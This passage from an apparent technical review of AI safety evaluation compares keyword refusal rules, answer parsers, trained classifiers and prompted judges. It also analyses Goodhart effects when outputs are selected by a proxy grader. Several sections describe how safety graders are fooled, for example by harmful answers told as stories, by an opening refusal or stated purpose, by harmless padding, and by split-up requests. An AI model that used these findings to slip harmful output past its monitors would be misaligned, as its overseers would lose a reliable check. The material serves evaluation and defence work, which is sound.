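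Quan and colleagues' main experiment shows that compliance can be a poor measure of harm. Ten of their 32 models never refused a toxin request, but the share of outputs that passed computational screens for a plausible toxin ranged from 0% to 24.4% across those ten, depending mostly on how good the model was at biology. These screens predict toxicity but don't establish that a sequence would work in a laboratory.

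StrongREJECT replaced the phrase list with a model that reads the request and the response. The model judges whether the response refuses and rates how convincing and specific it is from 1 to 5. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reproduces its prompt.

*SORRY-Bench* kept the keyword rule only as a baseline. The rule's agreement with human labels, measured by kappa, was 0.37, compared with 0.79 for a prompted GPT-4o and 0.84 for a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4o took about 260 seconds to grade the full benchmark, so the rule saved only about four minutes. Quan and colleagues used a fine-tuned judge from *SORRY-Bench*, a 7-billion-parameter model that runs on a single graphics processor, and measured its kappa at 0.80.

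The two replacements fix different problems. The *SORRY-Bench* judge recognises refusals in unfamiliar wording, but it still measures only whether the model complied. To detect empty jailbreaks, an evaluator needs a grader that also rates the content of the response, as StrongREJECT's does.

### Answer parsers are string rules too

Teams that have replaced a refusal list with a model judge, or that use multiple-choice questions, usually still rely on a string rule, because their code often extracts the verdict or answer with a regular expression (a search pattern). For example, a pattern that matches the first standalone capital letter would record "A better choice is C" as answer A.

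Bugs in string-matching rules can have large effects and still be hard to see. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a study with 62,808 observations of six frontier models, describes a faulty pattern that created a gap of 48 percentage points on one benchmark. The scores looked normal, and the author found the bug only by reading raw responses next to their scores. The same check showed that keyword-based refusal grading would have created or reversed five of the study's findings, because it mistook long explanatory refusals for partial compliance.

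The post also describes a joint exercise in late 2024 in which government AI safety bodies in the US, the UK and Singapore ran the same maths benchmark on the same model and got different results. They traced the discrepancy to output parsing and token limits. These can interact, since a response cut off before its last line has no final answer to parse. Maths answers are among the easiest to grade, so free-text safety verdicts are unlikely to be easier.

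A team can also treat an unreadable verdict as an abstention instead of counting it as safe or dropping the item. Jeon and colleagues did this when they combined seven judges by majority vote. Abstaining avoids a built-in lean towards "safe", but fewer judges then decide some of the labels. Reporting the number of unreadable outputs for each model is easy and would expose most of these failures.

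### Where a rule is good enough

A string-matching rule works well when the string is what the evaluator wants to detect. If the model must answer with a single letter and the grader rejects anything else, there is little room for a grading error. An evaluator can also plant a random string in a chatbot's instructions and search its outputs for that string. A match is close to proof of a leak, but the absence of a match is weaker evidence that nothing leaked, because the model might have spelled the string backwards or encoded it.

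*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) tested the graders in Garak, an open-source tool that attacks a model and grades the results. Rules make up 82% of Garak's built-in graders. The study compared the default graders with a prompted Grok 4.1, using GPT-5.2's verdicts as the reference. GPT-5.2 had matched a human annotator on 93% of 200 responses.

Overall, the default graders were right 72% of the time and Grok 89%. But the defaults scored 100% on a test built around the standard strings that antivirus and spam filters recognise, and beat Grok 88% to 79% on a test of whether models reproduce known text. On requests to generate malware, where a successful answer can take many forms, the defaults scored 21%. The comparison covers only the 22 of 25 attack types on which the two graders often disagreed, so it understates the defaults' accuracy across the whole tool.

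Refusal rules are also more defensible when the only question is whether the model refused. Evaluators measure needless refusals with XSTest, a set of safe requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that string matching agreed with human annotators on 90.0% of XSTest responses, with a kappa of 0.80. WildGuard, a trained classifier, agreed with them on 96.3%, with a kappa of 0.93. Both comparisons leave out responses on which the annotators disagreed, which were probably the hardest to classify.

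*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) uses string matching for needless refusals and Llama Guard 3 for attacks, on the grounds that refusal and harm need different measurements. String matching still depends on refusals having standard wording. On a base model, which has not been trained how to refuse, it gave a refusal rate of 0.4%, while Llama Guard gave 3.2%.

A rule can also save money as a first filter. When the HarmBench list marked a response in Quan and colleagues' sample as a refusal, it was right 93% of the time. A team could accept those verdicts and send everything else to a better, more expensive grader, which would have had 57 fewer of the 200 responses to grade. This is riskier under attacks that lead a model to apologise and then answer, because the rule would count those responses as refusals and they would never reach the better grader.

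## Where small models and trained classifiers go wrong

A trained classifier can learn something close to a phrase list. It learns whatever separates the unsafe training examples from the safe ones, which may be a tone, a format or an opening apology instead of the harm itself. The labels often come from other models, so the classifier also learns those models' mistakes. In use, it may receive only part of the conversation. Many small prompted models react to the same surface features, even though they need no labelled examples.

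### Learning what tends to go with harm

Suppose 80% of the safe responses in a human-labelled set contain an apology and hardly any of the unsafe ones do. A grader that only detects apologies will agree with the humans most of the time. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, use a similar example to argue that such a set cannot show whether a grader recognises safety or apologies. The difference appears only on new data, such as a response in which a jailbroken model apologises and then complies.

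Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much classifiers rely on shortcuts of this kind. The classifiers use a language model's internal activations to predict whether a prompt is malicious. Fomin trained them on 18 public datasets and scored them by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random malicious prompt above a random benign one. AUC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, but fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time for testing. The classifiers therefore misordered about one pair in 11 on held-out datasets, compared with one in 250 on datasets they had trained on.

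Several of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a classifier could label their prompts correctly just by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. But the drop also appeared on datasets that mix malicious and benign prompts, where accuracy was 12.5 points lower if the dataset was new to the classifier. Reweighting the examples and adversarial training did not close the gap. Fomin studied prompts, and classifiers of responses may behave differently, although they often learn from the same public datasets.

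Guard models can show a similar drop. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that Nemotron-Safety-8B's accuracy fell from 64.8% on public benchmark prompts to 24.1% on new ones. The model may have overfit to public benchmarks. The new prompts may also have been harder, but difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the drop, because Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points.

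### Same content, different style

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four trained classifiers on 100 responses, half of them unsafe. They had another model rewrite each response as a list, a news report or a story, and collected new human labels. These matched the original labels on at least 99% of the responses, so the rewriting hardly changed which responses people considered harmful. The table gives the share of unsafe responses that each classifier missed.

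| Classifier | Original | List | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |

When harmful responses were told as stories, the HarmBench classifier missed 18 of 50, up from 6. Putting them in lists made almost no difference, perhaps because harmful answers in the training data are often lists of steps. Llama Guard 3 instead wrongly flagged three more safe responses when they were told as stories. Each response counts for two percentage points, so the smaller changes mean little.

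Of the classifiers Eiras and colleagues tested, WildGuard scored best on the original responses. When they surrounded each response with harmless text, WildGuard rated all 50 unsafe ones safe, while the HarmBench classifier missed no more than before. A long enough harmless addition fooled the HarmBench classifier too. A team choosing a classifier by its accuracy on the original responses would have chosen the one that was easiest to fool.

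Prompted models have the same weakness. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant asked 11 of them which of two responses was safer. In one test, the responses differed only in that one began with an apology, so the right answer was a tie. Nine of the 11 judges favoured the response with the apology, and GPT-4 Turbo did so almost every time. Command R favoured the one without it, and Command R Plus was close to neutral. In a more realistic test, the responses came from two different models, and adding an apology to all of one model's responses moved its win rate by up to 15 points.

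The larger model in a family wasn't reliably better. Claude 3 Sonnet was less biased toward responses with apologies than the smaller Claude 3 Haiku, but Llama 3 70B was more biased toward them than Llama 3 8B. Models that agreed more with human raters didn't tend to be more robust either. All of these models date from 2023 and 2024. They were also asked which of two responses was safer, which probably makes an apology more conspicuous than grading one response at a time.

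In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) had graders judge single replies, and used some newer models. They added fixed text before or after 600 otherwise unchanged replies from JailbreakBench and counted how many correct verdicts flipped. They also had most of the graders score the unaltered replies three times, to measure how often each grader's verdict changes on the same reply.

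Adding text to harmful content changes some small graders' verdicts much more than others'. Putting a short refusal in front of the harmful text flipped 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts, while its verdicts differed only 0.5% of the time when it graded the same text again. The same refusal flipped 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts. A sentence claiming a legitimate purpose flipped 12.3% of Llama Guard 4's verdicts, but none of the additions changed the verdicts of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open guard model from OpenAI, by more than its normal variation between runs.

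On the unaltered replies, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku agreed 94.2% of the time, more than any other pair. A team that used Claude Haiku as the reference judge and chose the proxy that agreed with it most often would have picked GPT-4o-mini and seen no sign of the problem.

The flip rate also varied by topic and by the model being judged. The added refusal flipped 46% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on disinformation but none of its 17 verdicts on malware, possibly because a framing sentence blends into prose but not into code. It flipped 39% of verdicts on replies from Vicuna-13B and 8% on replies from GPT-4. If both models had started opening their harmful answers with a refusal like this, Vicuna would have appeared to improve much more than GPT-4.

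Grading each altered reply three times and taking the majority barely helped, since 18.2% of verdicts still flipped. Flips fell to 1.7% when Zhou and colleagues used a different grading prompt, telling GPT-4o-mini to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing and look only for specific, actionable harmful content. The original prompt already included a warning that a refusal followed by harmful detail is unsafe, so a team can't assume such a warning works without testing it.

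Most of the effect came from additions that make a claim, such as a refusal or a stated purpose. Text that changed only the tone flipped about 2% of verdicts on the two vulnerable graders. Some additions made graders stricter. With a moralising ending added, Llama Guard 4 caught 16 harmful replies that it had missed before. Human annotators confirmed 90 of 100 flips as grader errors and traced the other ten to wrong labels in the benchmark.

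### The wording of the rules

The wording of a prompted grader's instructions can also affect its verdict. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* tested this by rewording the safety policy while keeping the agents' behaviour fixed. A rewrite counted as equivalent only if three annotators agreed that it kept the policy's meaning.

Some flips happen without any rewording. GPT-5.4-mini changed 6.8% of its verdicts when given the same prompt again, even at temperature zero, the setting meant to minimise randomness. After the study subtracted this background rate for each judge, the remaining flip rate peaked at 9.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2, when the rewrite moved the policy's exceptions to the front, and at 10.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, when the rewrite changed only the sentence structure. For GPT-5.4-mini it never exceeded 2.7%.

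A deliberate switch from a strict policy to a lenient one flipped between 32% and 71% of verdicts. Of the 398 flips across the four small judges, 397 went from unsafe to safe, as expected. By the paper's own figures, the policy change had several times the effect of meaningless rewording, although the paper concludes that judges react to both with comparable strength. The judges do follow the policy, but the wording adds an error that matters when a team compares rates a few points apart.

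For the small judges, 18% to 43% of flips fell on clear-cut cases under equivalent rewrites, where a flip is hardest to excuse. The frontier model GPT-5.6 Sol had no excess flips, but 31% of the flips it did have were of this kind, and the paper counts that against it. Half of the test items were clear-cut and three of the five rewrites were equivalent, so flips scattered at random would give about 30%. GPT-5.6 Sol's 31% therefore looks like noise, but DeepSeek's 43% is harder to attribute to chance.

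The ranking of judges also depended on the policy. GPT-5.4-mini was the small judge least affected by rewording under the first policy but the most affected under a second, so a team needs to run this check with the policy it uses.

### Labels from other judges

Jeon and colleagues trained their encoders on 563,216 responses from 16 models. Human labels would have cost nearly $1 million at the crowd-work rate for essays, so they used the majority vote of seven automated judges instead.

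The judges often disagreed. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders, was 0.232 overall and only 0.095 on attacks that split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. In two pairs of judges, the grading prompt mattered more than the model. One pair ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one judge with StrongREJECT's prompt and the other with a general safety prompt, and had a kappa of 0.033. The other pair, the judges from *SORRY-Bench* and AILuminate (an industry safety benchmark), had a kappa of 0.668 although they ran on models from different companies.

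A majority vote cancels mistakes the judges make independently, but not those they share. If four of the seven judges pass harmful responses that open with a warning, every such response enters the training set labeled "safe", and the encoder learns to pass such responses.

To get cleaner labels, Jeon and colleagues kept only the responses that no judge flagged or that at least five flagged. This removed 45% of the data and raised kappa to 0.805. Removing disagreements always raises agreement, so the increase isn't evidence that the remaining labels are correct. An encoder trained on the filtered data has also seen few borderline responses, which are the ones a safety team most needs help with.

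The choice of labelling judge can change a study's conclusion. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) tested a safety patch for fine-tuned models, using three open-weight judges to grade 275,966 items. All three gave the same label on only 22.4% of them. For some of the smaller models, using a single judge instead of the majority vote changed whether the patch appeared to improve or reduce safety.

If the same judge labels both the training data and the test data, the test can't reveal the errors a classifier has copied from that judge. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a small classifier trained on labels from a larger guard model, the "teacher". Its developers did not use the teacher to label the test set, because the scores would then have measured agreement with the teacher, and a classifier that copied it exactly,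 mistakes included, would have scored 100%. The teacher received at most 512 tokens of each training prompt, so a prompt with a harmful request further down could be labeled "safe" however good the teacher was.

### What the encoders' scores measure

Jeon and colleagues tested the encoders on 42,899 responses from four newer models, and then on a subset where the judges mostly agreed. The table shows F1 on each set, with ranges covering two trained versions of each encoder.

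| Grader | F1, all responses | F1, high-agreement subset |
|---|---|---|
| AILuminate judge | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| *SORRY-Bench* judge | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Ettin, 150 million parameters | 0.55 | 0.80–0.85 |
| Ettin, 400 million parameters | 0.45 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, general safety prompt | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| StrongREJECT judge | 0.29 | 0.96 |

The smaller encoder's exact score on all responses was 0.547. Jeon and colleagues attribute its improvement on the subset mainly to less noise in the labels. But the Claude judge, which was unchanged, went from 0.32 to an almost perfect score. The subset leaves out the responses that graders get wrong, and its construction guarantees the judges 100% precision. A team that expects contested responses should ignore the right-hand column.

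The left-hand column has a different problem because its labels, according to the paper, describe the requests and not the responses. A refusal of a harmful request would then count as unsafe, so a grader that correctly passed it would be scored as missing an unsafe response, which lowers its measured recall. If a request labelled safe got a harmful answer, a correct flag would be scored as a false alarm, which lowers measured precision. A grader that judged only the request could get a perfect score.

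However, the results don't quite fit that description. The published precision, recall and flagging rates imply that only about 4.8% of the responses were labeled unsafe, even though 1,200 of the 1,400 requests came from AILuminate, whose requests are written to provoke hazardous answers. The Claude judge also flagged 99.4% of the responses labeled unsafe but only a quarter of all responses, which would be surprising if many of those labeled unsafe were refusals. The labels may depend on the responses in some way that the paper doesn't explain.

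Either way, the F1 scores are weak evidence of how accurate the encoders are. The ranking isn't much more reliable, since the AILuminate judge came first on a test set drawn mostly from AILuminate.

### Missing turns

The smaller encoder missed 50.6% of unsafe responses to split-up requests, compared with 30.5% for single prompts. In a split-up request, the attacker asks four innocent-looking questions and then has the model combine the answers. Jeon and colleagues attribute the smaller encoder's trouble with these attacks to the missing earlier turns, since the encoders see only the last exchange.

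The larger encoder's miss rate was only 11.6% on split-up requests, slightly lower than its 13.2% on single prompts. Both encoders had the same input, so the missing turns can't be the whole explanation. In this attack, the last answer brings the harmful material together, so the input contains most of the evidence. The near-random labels for split-up requests in the training data may have contributed as much to the errors.

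The larger encoder also flagged far more responses. The counts below come from applying the published precision and recall to the full test set, in which 4.8% of responses are labelled unsafe.

| | 150 million parameters | 400 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses caught | about 1,190 | about 1,750 |
| Unsafe responses missed | about 870 | about 300 |
| False alarms | about 1,100 | about 4,000 |

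The larger encoder caught roughly 570 more unsafe responses and raised 2,900 more false alarms, or about five for each extra catch. The two encoders had almost the same AUC (0.939 for the smaller, 0.929 for the larger), so much of the difference in misses probably comes from their different thresholds. A lower threshold might have given the smaller encoder a similar miss rate. The AUC figures don't separate the attack types, so the larger encoder could still have a real advantage on split-up requests.

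Leaving out earlier turns matters more when the last answer looks harmless without them. If a user lists two chemicals early on and the final answer is "yes, add the second to the first", a grader that sees only the last exchange cannot identify the mixture the model approved. Giving the grader the whole conversation might fix that, but using a larger grader won't.

### Dedicated classifiers against prompted models

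*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared the 13-billion-parameter HarmBench classifier with three small prompted models on 596 responses. Three people had labelled each response, and 45% of the responses were harmful by majority vote. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Grader | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Unsafe rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
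| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 90% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, prompted | 81.0% | 64.8% | 77% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 94.0% | 17.4% | 62% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 88.9% | 5.9% | 57% | 3% |

The classifier slightly overestimates the unsafe rate, while the smallest Qwen model estimates it at close to zero. Both Qwen models have higher precision than the classifier, so a team that checked only a sample of flagged responses would have preferred them.

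Gao then added harmless framing to the responses that each grader had correctly flagged. At least one kind of framing reversed the verdict on 57% of Phi's correct flags, 83% of the larger Qwen's and all 16 of the smaller Qwen's, but only 3.4% of the classifier's. However, an attack that used the classifier's weights flipped 21 of 30 verdicts, and the same classifier did badly on the stories in the test by Eiras and colleagues. It is better at detecting a harmful answer with text added around it than one written in another style.

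Gao recommends dedicated classifiers over prompted models. That is reasonable advice for choosing among these four graders, but the comparison favours the classifier. HarmBench built the set of 596 responses to validate that classifier, the prompted models were all far from the frontier, and Gao did not tune their prompts. A better prompt removed most of GPT-4o-mini's weakness in the study by Zhou and colleagues, so it might have raised recall here too.

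The HarmBench classifier has also outperformed a much larger model. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) compared it with a prompted GPT-4 and two other trained graders on two samples of 50 human-labelled responses. The classifier did best on both, with accuracies of 82% and 90% and kappas of 0.64 and 0.80. It made nine errors on the first sample and five on the second, so its lead over GPT-4 may come from a few responses. GPT-4 is also an old model now, and a prompted system, JADES, did best in Mu's comparison of jailbreak graders.

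A small classifier can plausibly outperform a prompted model because it has learned one benchmark's definition of harm from many examples, while the prompted model has only a paragraph of instructions. The classifier keeps this advantage as long as the team wants that definition and the responses being graded resemble the training examples.

### What a smaller model costs in accuracy

Dev and colleagues compared how full-size models and their smaller versions graded HarmBench responses that human raters had scored from 0 to 3. The error below is the average difference between the model's score and the human score, as a share of the scale.

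| Grader | Average error |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9.8% |
| GPT-4o | 10.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 11.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.6% |
| Prometheus 13B | 34.6% |

GPT-4.1 mini was so close to GPT-4.1 that the difference could be chance, while GPT-4o mini was more clearly behind GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 mini did slightly better than the full model on student essays, and the two did almost equally well on logs of an agent ordering DNA. The smaller GPT-4.1 nano made about three times as many errors on those logs, so a grader can be too small. These models are now old, and the gaps may be different for current ones.

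Prometheus is an open model fine-tuned to grade text in general. Dev and colleagues attribute its poor result mainly to its old base model, from the Llama 2 generation. But the HarmBench classifier, which also started from Llama 2 and has the same number of parameters, got only 10% of verdicts wrong on what appears to be the same set of 596 responses. Although the two error measures differ and the set favors the HarmBench classifier, the gap suggests that training on the specific task matters more than the age of the base model.

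Simple instructions worked best. When a model rewrote the HarmBench grading prompt into a longer, more structured one, average error rose to about 44% for both GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. Small models seemed to benefit from having less to do at once. On biology answers graded against long rubrics, Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 26% to 16% when it checked one rubric item per call.

Judging by average error, miniature models look like good general-purpose graders, but average error doesn't show how many unsafe responses each one misses. About 45% of the HarmBench responses are harmful. A grader that gave the lowest score to one in five of those and matched the human raters on everything else would have an average error of about 9%, slightly better than GPT-4.1's. A grader that caught every harmful response but scored the safe ones a little too harshly could have the same error. A team would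 have to measure a miniature model's recall separately before using it as a proxy.

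## Choosing outputs, prompts and pipelines by the cheap score

A validation test measures a grader on responses that weren't selected by score, but many teams go on to use the grader for selection. They sample several replies and send the user the one it rates safest, keep the system prompt with the lowest unsafe rate, or move to a cheaper model because the unsafe rate stayed the same. The selected options tend to be ones the grader rates as safer than they are, so it is wrong about them more often than its test results suggest.

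### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms covered by Goodhart's law, each of which can affect a proxy grader.

In *regressional* Goodhart, the score is the true value plus noise, so picking the highest score also favors replies whose scores were raised by noise. A prompted grader that sometimes changes its verdict on the same reply will occasionally give a harmful reply a high safety score. The more replies a team samples, the more this noise inflates the winning reply's score.

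In *extremal* Goodhart, selection reaches extreme cases where the usual relationship between score and goal no longer holds. Suppose a classifier has learned from ordinary replies that those with more warnings are usually less harmful. A search for the highest safety score could select a reply unlike any in the training data, with fifteen warnings and a working recipe for a poison.

In *causal* Goodhart, someone changes a feature that correlates with the goal but does not cause it. For example, safe replies often begin with an apology. If a team tells its model to begin every reply with one, a grader that scores apologetic replies as safer will give a lower unsafe rate, but the replies will be as harmful as before. The same grader error can also do damage when the team only picks among existing replies, but Manheim and Garrabrant would class that effect as regressional or extremal.

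In *adversarial* Goodhart, other people respond to the measure to further their own goals. If a company pays contractors for every jailbreak that a string-matching rule counts, the contractors can earn money with prompts that make the model produce garbled text. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story in which the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras for the reward.

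*Embedded Agency* (2019), a theory paper about agents that are part of the world they act in, calls regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to deal with, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. A team that knows how noisy its scores are can shrink each one towards the average. However, if every score is equally noisy, the order stays the same, so the same reply wins and only the estimate of its safety improves. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because the grader's behaviour changes sharply outside the familiar range.

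### How much of the possible gain remains

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Suppose a model writes n replies to one prompt. Their true safety has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and it has a correlation of ρ with the proxy's safety score across the replies to that prompt. If both are normally distributed, a reply that scores z standard deviations above the average has an expected true safety of

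μ + ρσz

The highest of n proxy scores is, on average, eₙ standard deviations above the mean, where eₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The candidate with that score therefore has an expected true safety of μ + ρσeₙ. Choosing with a perfect grader would give μ + σeₙ, and choosing at random would give μ. So choosing by the proxy achieves a fraction ρ of the possible gain for any n, and the selection loss is (1 − ρ)σeₙ.

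The next table gives the results for a correlation of 0.27, in standard deviations.

| Replies per prompt | Gain by the proxy's own score | True gain | Selection loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.48 | 1.29 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.68 | 1.83 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.88 | 2.37 |

The true gain grows with the number of replies, but the loss grows faster. A team that looks only at the proxy's score sees the gain it would have gotten with a perfect grader.

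This formula uses the correlation among replies to the same prompt, which most validation reports leave out. Landesberg measured it in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), using 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four replies from Llama models, and GPT-5 scored every reply from 0 to 100. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels across all replies, but only 0.27 within prompts. Choosing replies by GPT-5's score achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choice would have achieved. It picked the best reply 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

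These labels measure the replies' general quality, not their safety, and Landesberg notes that they too are only proxies for true quality. The gap between the two correlations could easily be as large for a safety grader. About three quarters of the variation in GPT-5's scores was between prompts, because some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor ones. Similarly, a safety grader that detects dangerous requests will give low scores to all the replies to them, so its scores will correlate well with harm overall even if it cannot distinguish a refusal from a working answer to the same request.

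Landesberg also tested five other judges on a sample of 500 prompts, and their results are close to the normal formula.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

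The recovered share is within six percentage points of the within-prompt correlation for every judge, so a team can use that correlation to roughly forecast the share, though this may not always work. In a pilot with fresh samples from a single model, which is how teams usually choose among replies, the overall correlation was 0.70 but the judge recovered only 2.2% of the gain. The pilot had just 24 prompts, so the 2.2% is very uncertain.

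Easy comparisons inflate the overall figure. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful replies to the main set, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and the recovered share from 21% to 67%, although GPT-5 was no better at separating similar replies. Plain refusals inflate a safety grader's test results in the same way. Calibrating the scores to trusted labels did not help, because a correction that preserves the order of the scores almost never changes which reply is chosen.

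### Ties and pairwise judging

Part of the problem was that GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores. It gave two replies to the same prompt identical scores 67% of the time, so the choice between them was random. Landesberg therefore showed GPT-5 both replies together and asked which was better. On 7,000 pairs, this cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised the recovered share from 21% to 61%. The pairs included 500 easy ones, which raised the recovered share for both methods, but both judged the same pairs, so the easy ones don't explain the improvement.

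The advantage of pairwise judging may not carry over to choices among more replies. With four replies per prompt, the pairwise method recovered 51% of the gain, compared with 21% for separate scores, but hardly any prompt had a complete set of comparisons. In a stricter test that compared every pair and accounted for the tokens used, pairwise judging did worse than separate scores. Landesberg also argues that coarse scores are not the whole explanation, because rounding them to 20 levels changed nothing. That result is weak evidence, since GPT-5 was already using about 20 levels.

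Ties are an even bigger problem for a grader that answers only "safe" or "unsafe". Suppose a proxy has 40% recall and 99.8% specificity, and a model gives an unsafe reply 10% of the time, independently for each sample. The team samples four replies and sends one that the proxy passes. A perfect grader would reduce the unsafe rate to 0.01%, because all four replies would have to be unsafe. With the proxy, 6.3% of the chosen replies are unsafe, and sampling 400 replies instead of four would not lower that rate. The unsafe rate measured by the proxy would be almost zero.

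This proxy recovers about 37% of the possible gain, although its verdicts correlate at 0.60 with the truth. The normal formula would overestimate the gain here, so a team with a yes-or-no grader should measure the unsafe rate among the chosen replies directly. An attacker who samples repeatedly has the opposite problem of collecting the proxy's false positives.

### When selecting harder does harm

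In the normal case, more selection always brings some true gain. Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) that real proxies can do worse. They studied reward models, which are trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Human labels were too expensive for the experiment, so a 6-billion-parameter reward model supplied the preferences instead. They trained smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those preferences, then used the proxies either to pick the best of n answers or to train a model by reinforcement learning.

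With both methods, the true score rose at first and then fell as optimisation continued. For the best of n answers, it followed the curve

true gain = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual output, and d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. They link part of α to regressional Goodhart and attribute the decline, β, mainly to extremal Goodhart. Larger proxies had a smaller β. The models are from the GPT-3 generation, so the constants are of historical interest, but the rise and fall is still the standard picture of overoptimisation.

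Whether such a decline occurs depends partly on how common very large errors are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, model the proxy score as the goal plus an independent error and study what happens as the cutoff for selection rises. The result depends on the tail of the error distribution, where the probability of an error falls very fast with its size if the distribution is normal and slowly if it is a power law.

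| Goal | Proxy's error | Effect of selecting harder |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The goal keeps improving |
| Bounded | Exponential | The goal improves, then levels off |
| Bounded | Power law | The goal improves, then falls back to its average |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The proxy becomes a nearly perfect guide |
| Power law | Power law with a much thicker tail | The proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores |

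When the error has a thick tail, an extremely high score almost always reflects an extremely large error and is little evidence of how well the item meets the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that keeping only the top 1% of items could then require a correlation of 0.99995 between proxy and goal. With a correlation of 0.99, a team should keep at least about 14%. These figures assume a bounded goal and power-law errors, and a grader with milder errors would allow much stricter selection.

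In this model, selection is "harmful" when it gives a worse result than selecting less. If the error is independent of the goal, a safer reply is always at least as likely as a less safe one to reach any given score, so selection can't do worse than a random choice. It can do worse only if the error depends on the goal, as in a case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct. Their errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal, but the errors on the worst items have the thickest tail, so selecting by the proxy makes the goal worse without limit.

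A safety grader's errors plausibly have this pattern. The grader is unlikely to make a large error on a plain refusal, but it may give an excellent safety score to a harmful answer written as a story.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) extended the theory to errors that depend on the goal in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. When the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, selection keeps improving the goal, as it does when the two are independent. They call this case "benign" because the goal rises even though its correlation with the proxy disappears among the top scores. In their second case, the error has a thick tail and tends to be largest where the goal is lowest. Selection then drives the goal down to its minimum, and does so faster when the tail is thinner. To predict whether selection will help, a team therefore needs to know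 which responses its grader is most wrong about, as well as how large the largest errors are.

Errors in verdicts and in scores from 1 to 10 have no power-law tail, because they can't exceed the length of the scale. A team can instead measure what share of the best-scoring replies are harmful, and whether that share rises as it selects more strictly.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can predict the point at which optimising a proxy becomes harmful, and call for a limit on the optimisation of general-purpose AI. The argument is weaker when a team can check the grader against trusted labels. The team can use the grader to pick the best of 4, then 16, then 64 replies, have a reference judge score the winners each time, and stop when the judge's scores no longer improve. It would still have no guarantee about picking from more replies than it had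 tested.

The amount of labelled data sets a limit too. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for normally distributed rewards that

gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the allowed distance from the model's usual output, measured like d² above, M is the number of labelled comparisons behind the proxy, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Past a certain point, sampling more replies achieves nothing without more labels. The labels themselves have rapidly diminishing returns. If every response is relevant (p = 1), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this ceiling by only about 37%.

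Aouad and colleagues repeated the 2022 experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of the humans and up to 8,192 replies per prompt. The best achievable gain grew roughly as √ln M. For the smallest proxy, √ln M fitted only slightly better than ln M (R² of 0.992 against 0.990), so the exact curve is uncertain. Proportional growth fitted far worse.

### Choosing the grader

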